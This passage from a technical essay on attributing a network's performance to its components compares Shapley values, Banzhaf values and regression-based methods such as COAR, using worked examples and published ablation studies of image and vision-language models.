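The Shapley value is the best additive model that meets both demands. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, trace this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. One fixes b at v(∅) and the sum of the credits at v(N) − v(∅), then chooses the credits that minimise the squared prediction errors over all other coalitions. A coalition of s components has the weight

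(s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/(n − 2)!.

With three components, every weight is 1. Once the approximation is fixed to match the scores of the fully ablated and intact networks, the six remaining scores give two estimates of each component's credit, what it adds alone and what the intact network loses without it. These are 0 and 0.45 for A, 0 and 0.15 for B, and 0 and 0.05 for C. Least squares takes the midpoints, 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025, whose sum is 0.125 short of the required 0.45. It spreads this shortfall equally, which gives the Shapley values, 0.267, 0.117 and 0.067. This is also why ESENSC_rev2 and the equally corrected Banzhaf values matched them in this network.

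In larger networks, the weights favour the extremes. For the 51 connections of the Space Invaders controller, the coalitions with a single connection count 13 times as much, taken together, as those with 25. The coalitions with 50 connections count as much as the single ones. (Faigle and Grabisch print the reciprocal of the correct weight, a slip that a test with three components wouldn't catch.)

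Lundberg and Lee (2017) arrived at the same regression in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they explain a model's predictions in terms of its input features. They learned of the earlier result while preparing the paper. Their method, Kernel SHAP, uses the same weights up to a constant factor. Their formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces the approximation to be exact for both. In practice, they use these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting.

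Their model includes an intercept equal to the score of the empty coalition, so it has the correct form of efficiency. LIME, the earlier method they were modifying, has no intercept even though v(∅) may not be zero, as Pei (2018) points out in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*. For the three-component network, an unweighted fit without an intercept would predict an accuracy of 0 for the empty network and 109% for the intact one.

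Pei also derives the solution for any weights that depend only on coalition size. As in the earlier formula that sorts coalitions by size, every component gets an equal share of v(N) − v(∅), plus (n − 1)/n times a weighted average of the differences Pₛ − Mₛ. With the Shapley weights, every size counts equally in that average. For any of these weights, changing v(∅) alone therefore changes every credit by the same amount.

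Other weights would still give additive, symmetric credits with the right sum, but by Shapley's uniqueness theorem they must give credit to some null components. *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) has an example with equal weights and exact predictions for the empty and full sets, in which a sixth variable with no effect on the function gets a coefficient of −1/12. Requiring exact predictions for the fully ablated and intact networks, along with zero credit for null components, therefore means using weights that emphasise nearly empty networks as much as nearly intact ones.

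Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem, so being a best fit is not in itself a reason to prefer the Shapley value. An argument based on fit has to be about the particular errors that the fit minimises.

### A free intercept and equal weights

Hammer and Holzman also solved the simplest version of the problem, in which all coalitions have equal weight and no prediction has to be exact. The resulting credits are the Banzhaf values.

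If the predictions were too low or too high on average, adjusting b would reduce the squared error, so at the best fit the average prediction equals the average score. Adjusting cᵢ changes only the predictions for coalitions with i, so the averages must also agree over those coalitions, and therefore over the coalitions without i. In the additive model, the average prediction with i minus the average prediction without i is cᵢ, because every other component is present equally often in both groups. So cᵢ is the average score with i minus the average score without it, which is the Banzhaf value.

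For A, those averages are 0.7875 and 0.5, a difference of 0.2875. The average score over all eight coalitions is 0.64375, and subtracting half the sum of the credits gives an intercept of 0.3875.

| Intact components | Measured score | Shapley prediction | Banzhaf prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.3875 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.567 | 0.475 |
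| A, B | 0.90 | 0.883 | 0.8125 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.7625 |
| B, C | 0.50 | 0.683 | 0.6125 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.124 | 0.069 |

The free fit is off by 11 points for the empty network and 5 for the intact one, but its total squared error is just over half that of the Shapley fit. The Shapley predictions are also 8 points too high on average.

The free fit's advantage comes from A, B, C and the pair B and C, none of which can do the task. On the three coalitions that work, the Shapley predictions are closer every time. If the default score of a broken network means nothing, predicting it accurately has little value. The comparison shows how much requiring exactness at the empty network worsens the fit, but it doesn't show that the Banzhaf value describes the working network better.

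Additive models can also fail altogether, as with the ten-component network that scores 90 when intact and 50 if anything is missing. Each component's Shapley value is 4, so the Shapley fit predicts 70 for a network with half its components, which is 20 points too high. The free fit is accurate for nearly all the damaged networks, but it predicts 50.4 for the intact network instead of 90. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average score, and negative for anything worse. Over all 1,024 coalitions, R² is about 0.01 for the free fit and −280 for the Shapley fit. The Shapley values still add up to exactly 40, as required, so a correct sum doesn't show that the model fits well.

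Something like this happens in practice, though perhaps less dramatically. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests on the input features of language models in which SHAP values had an R² below zero and an ordinary sparse regression did much better.

One can keep the intercept free and change the weights instead. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, show that if the weights come from keeping each component intact with probability t, independently of the others, the best fit gives the weighted Banzhaf value for that t. Choosing t therefore means choosing the level of damage at which the credits should predict the network's output.

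### Predicting the effect of small ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) made that choice in COAR (component attribution by regression), which they introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. The method ablates random sets of components, records the outputs, and fits a separate additive model with a free intercept for each image. The recorded output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, which changes more smoothly than accuracy.

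| Network | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

The data include neither the fully ablated network nor anything close to it. Shah and colleagues set the ablated weights to zero, and they present the credits as predictions of the effects of the resulting unusual activations, not of a true removal.

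On new random ablations, the scores predicted from the credits had an average correlation with the actual scores of 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for ResNet-50. Leave-one-out values, the best of the four alternatives, reached 0.34 on ResNet-50. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so the additive model is useful but only an approximation. The correlation was higher for GPT-2, at 0.85 on short children's stories with 2.5% of the components ablated.

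Shah and colleagues then used the credits to edit networks, which doesn't require the credits to sum to a fixed total. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another network, an attacker's blue square in the corner of an image had lowered accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 filters brought it back to 84%.

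COAR's data don't determine its intercept or the sum of its credits, because every sample for ResNet-50 removes the same number of filters and leaves 21,584 intact. Raising every credit by 0.001 and lowering the intercept by 21.584 would change none of the predictions, so both values depend on which solution the regression software returns. This doesn't show up in the published correlations, because each test also uses ablations of a single size. Differences between credits are unaffected, but the sum of the credits is not a measure of the network's performance.

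In the three-component network, fitting only the pairs, which score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, also leaves the credits and intercept undetermined. Credits of 0.35, 0.05 and −0.05 with an intercept of 0.5 predict the scores perfectly, as do credits of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 with an intercept of zero. Sampling ablations of several sizes would determine the credits and intercept.

### When the fully ablated state is a working model

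Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, later applied the approach to the attention heads of ten models that answer questions about images. Each model had to name the main object in a picture. The researchers learned little from removing one head at a time. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, presumably because other heads compensate. So they ablated 75% of the heads at a time, 10,000 times per image, and fitted an additive model with a free intercept. The additive model explained more than 77% of the variance on held-out ablations, on average, for each of the ten models.

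Kim and colleagues' ablations are much milder than ablating 75% of ResNet-50, which would wreck it. They block only the information that a head carries from the image to the text, by replacing its image data with averages over 100 other pictures. With every head ablated, the model can still process the question and produce an answer, and lacks only the contents of this picture, so the reference state has a clear meaning. They scale the scores so that this state gets 0 and the intact model gets 1, but they don't require the credits to sum to 1. The sum requirement would be reasonable here, and the only argument for a free intercept is that it gives better predictions for partial ablations.

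These regressions take a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU-hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to credit pieces of a model's input without fitting new credits for every example. The method trains one model on random ablations to predict the credits from attention weights, then applies that model to new examples.

Butler and colleagues account for interactions, which the additive model lacks, by training decision trees on the results of random ablations and extracting the combinations that matter most. They used this method to prune heads from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, guided by the model's accuracy on history questions. The pruned models did better on test questions than those pruned with an additive model. During the random ablations, each head in those three layers had a 50% chance of being ablated, as for the Banzhaf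 value, but the other 29 layers stayed intact. Butler and colleagues concede that a model with interactions is harder to read because it no longer gives each component a single number.

### Exact only at the intact network

Since the objection to efficiency concerns the empty network, one could drop that half of the requirement and keep the other. The prediction then starts from the intact network and subtracts a loss for every missing component:

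predicted v(S) = v(N) − Σ cᵢ, summed over the components not in S.

With equal weights on all coalitions of the three-component network, a fit required to be exact only at the intact network gives credits of 0.3125, 0.1625 and 0.1125. Its sum of squared errors is 0.074, slightly above the free fit's 0.069. Requiring exactness only at the empty network gives 0.094, and requiring it at both gives the Shapley fit's 0.124. In this example, exactness at the empty network adds much more error than exactness at the intact network.

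The new constraint gives null components nonzero credit. It raises every Banzhaf value by the same 0.025, and a null component added to the network would get 0.02. In a large network, where each sample removes a thousand components, this credit is only about a thousandth of the free fit's error at the intact network. Anyone who needs exact zeros for null components can keep the free fit and report that error alongside the credits.

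The intercept is now v(N) minus the sum of the credits, which is 0.3625 here. It is an extrapolation of what the network would score with everything ablated if the losses kept adding up. The measured score is 0.50. The gap between the extrapolated and measured scores grows if we fit only small ablations. If we remove only one component at a time, the credits are the leave-one-out values, and the intercepts are as follows.

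| Network | Intact score | Sum of single losses | Intercept | Measured v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components, d = 0.5 | 95 | 65 | 30 | 50 |
| Cats and dogs, balanced test | 92 | 12 | 80 | 50 |
| Ten components, all needed | 90 | 400 | −310 | 50 |

The intercept is too high for the cat-and-dog classifier because A and B back each other up. It is far too low for the ten-component network because removing any one component already does the full damage. An accuracy of −310% is obviously impossible, but 30% or 80% could be mistaken for a real reference score, and a reader might then interpret the sum of the credits as the network's gain over that score.

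Noise makes the extrapolation worse. If every sample ablates 5% of the components and the fit is exact at the intact network, the credits must sum to 20 times the average loss in those samples, so any error in that average is multiplied by 20 in the intercept. Shah and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 credits on ablations of up to 15%, where the correlation had fallen from 0.74 to 0.68. That gradual decline doesn't show how accurate the credits would be at 100%, and Inception-v3's collapse at around a tenth of its filters shows that a trend can end abruptly. If v(∅) matters, it can be measured directly in one run.

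### Which ablations to sample

Once the fit no longer has to match the empty network's output, the credits depend on which ablations the experimenter samples. Shah and colleagues fitted ResNet-50 twice, with 5% and with 10% of its filters ablated. The credits from the 5% fit better predicted the effects of small ablations, and those from the 10% fit better predicted the effects of larger ones. Kim and colleagues tried shares from 12.5% to 87.5% and found that shares above half identified the important heads more efficiently. A critic can fairly say that such a method gives no single value for a component's contribution, and that an experimenter could try several shares and publish the most convenient result.

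The Shapley value involves the same kind of choice, because its weights also determine which ablations count. Those weights follow from the axioms, regardless of whether a network with one filter left is of interest. A sampling choice can instead follow the purpose. An engineer who plans to prune 5% of a network should fit the credits to ablations of about that size, while someone studying what a circuit can do alone needs much larger ones.

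The choice can also be tested. An experimenter can state the share ablated and the replacement value, hold back some ablations, and report how well the credits predict them, including at shares not used in the fit. This can't show which share is right for a given question, but it reveals credits that predict well only over a narrow range of shares. R² is better for this than a correlation, which would still be perfect if every prediction were exactly 20 points too high.

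The same test works for Shapley values, usually without running the network again, because the scores computed for the sampled orders can be reused. The predicted score for each coalition is v(∅) plus the credits of the intact components. Comparing these predictions with the computed scores shows at which coalition sizes the additive approximation holds.
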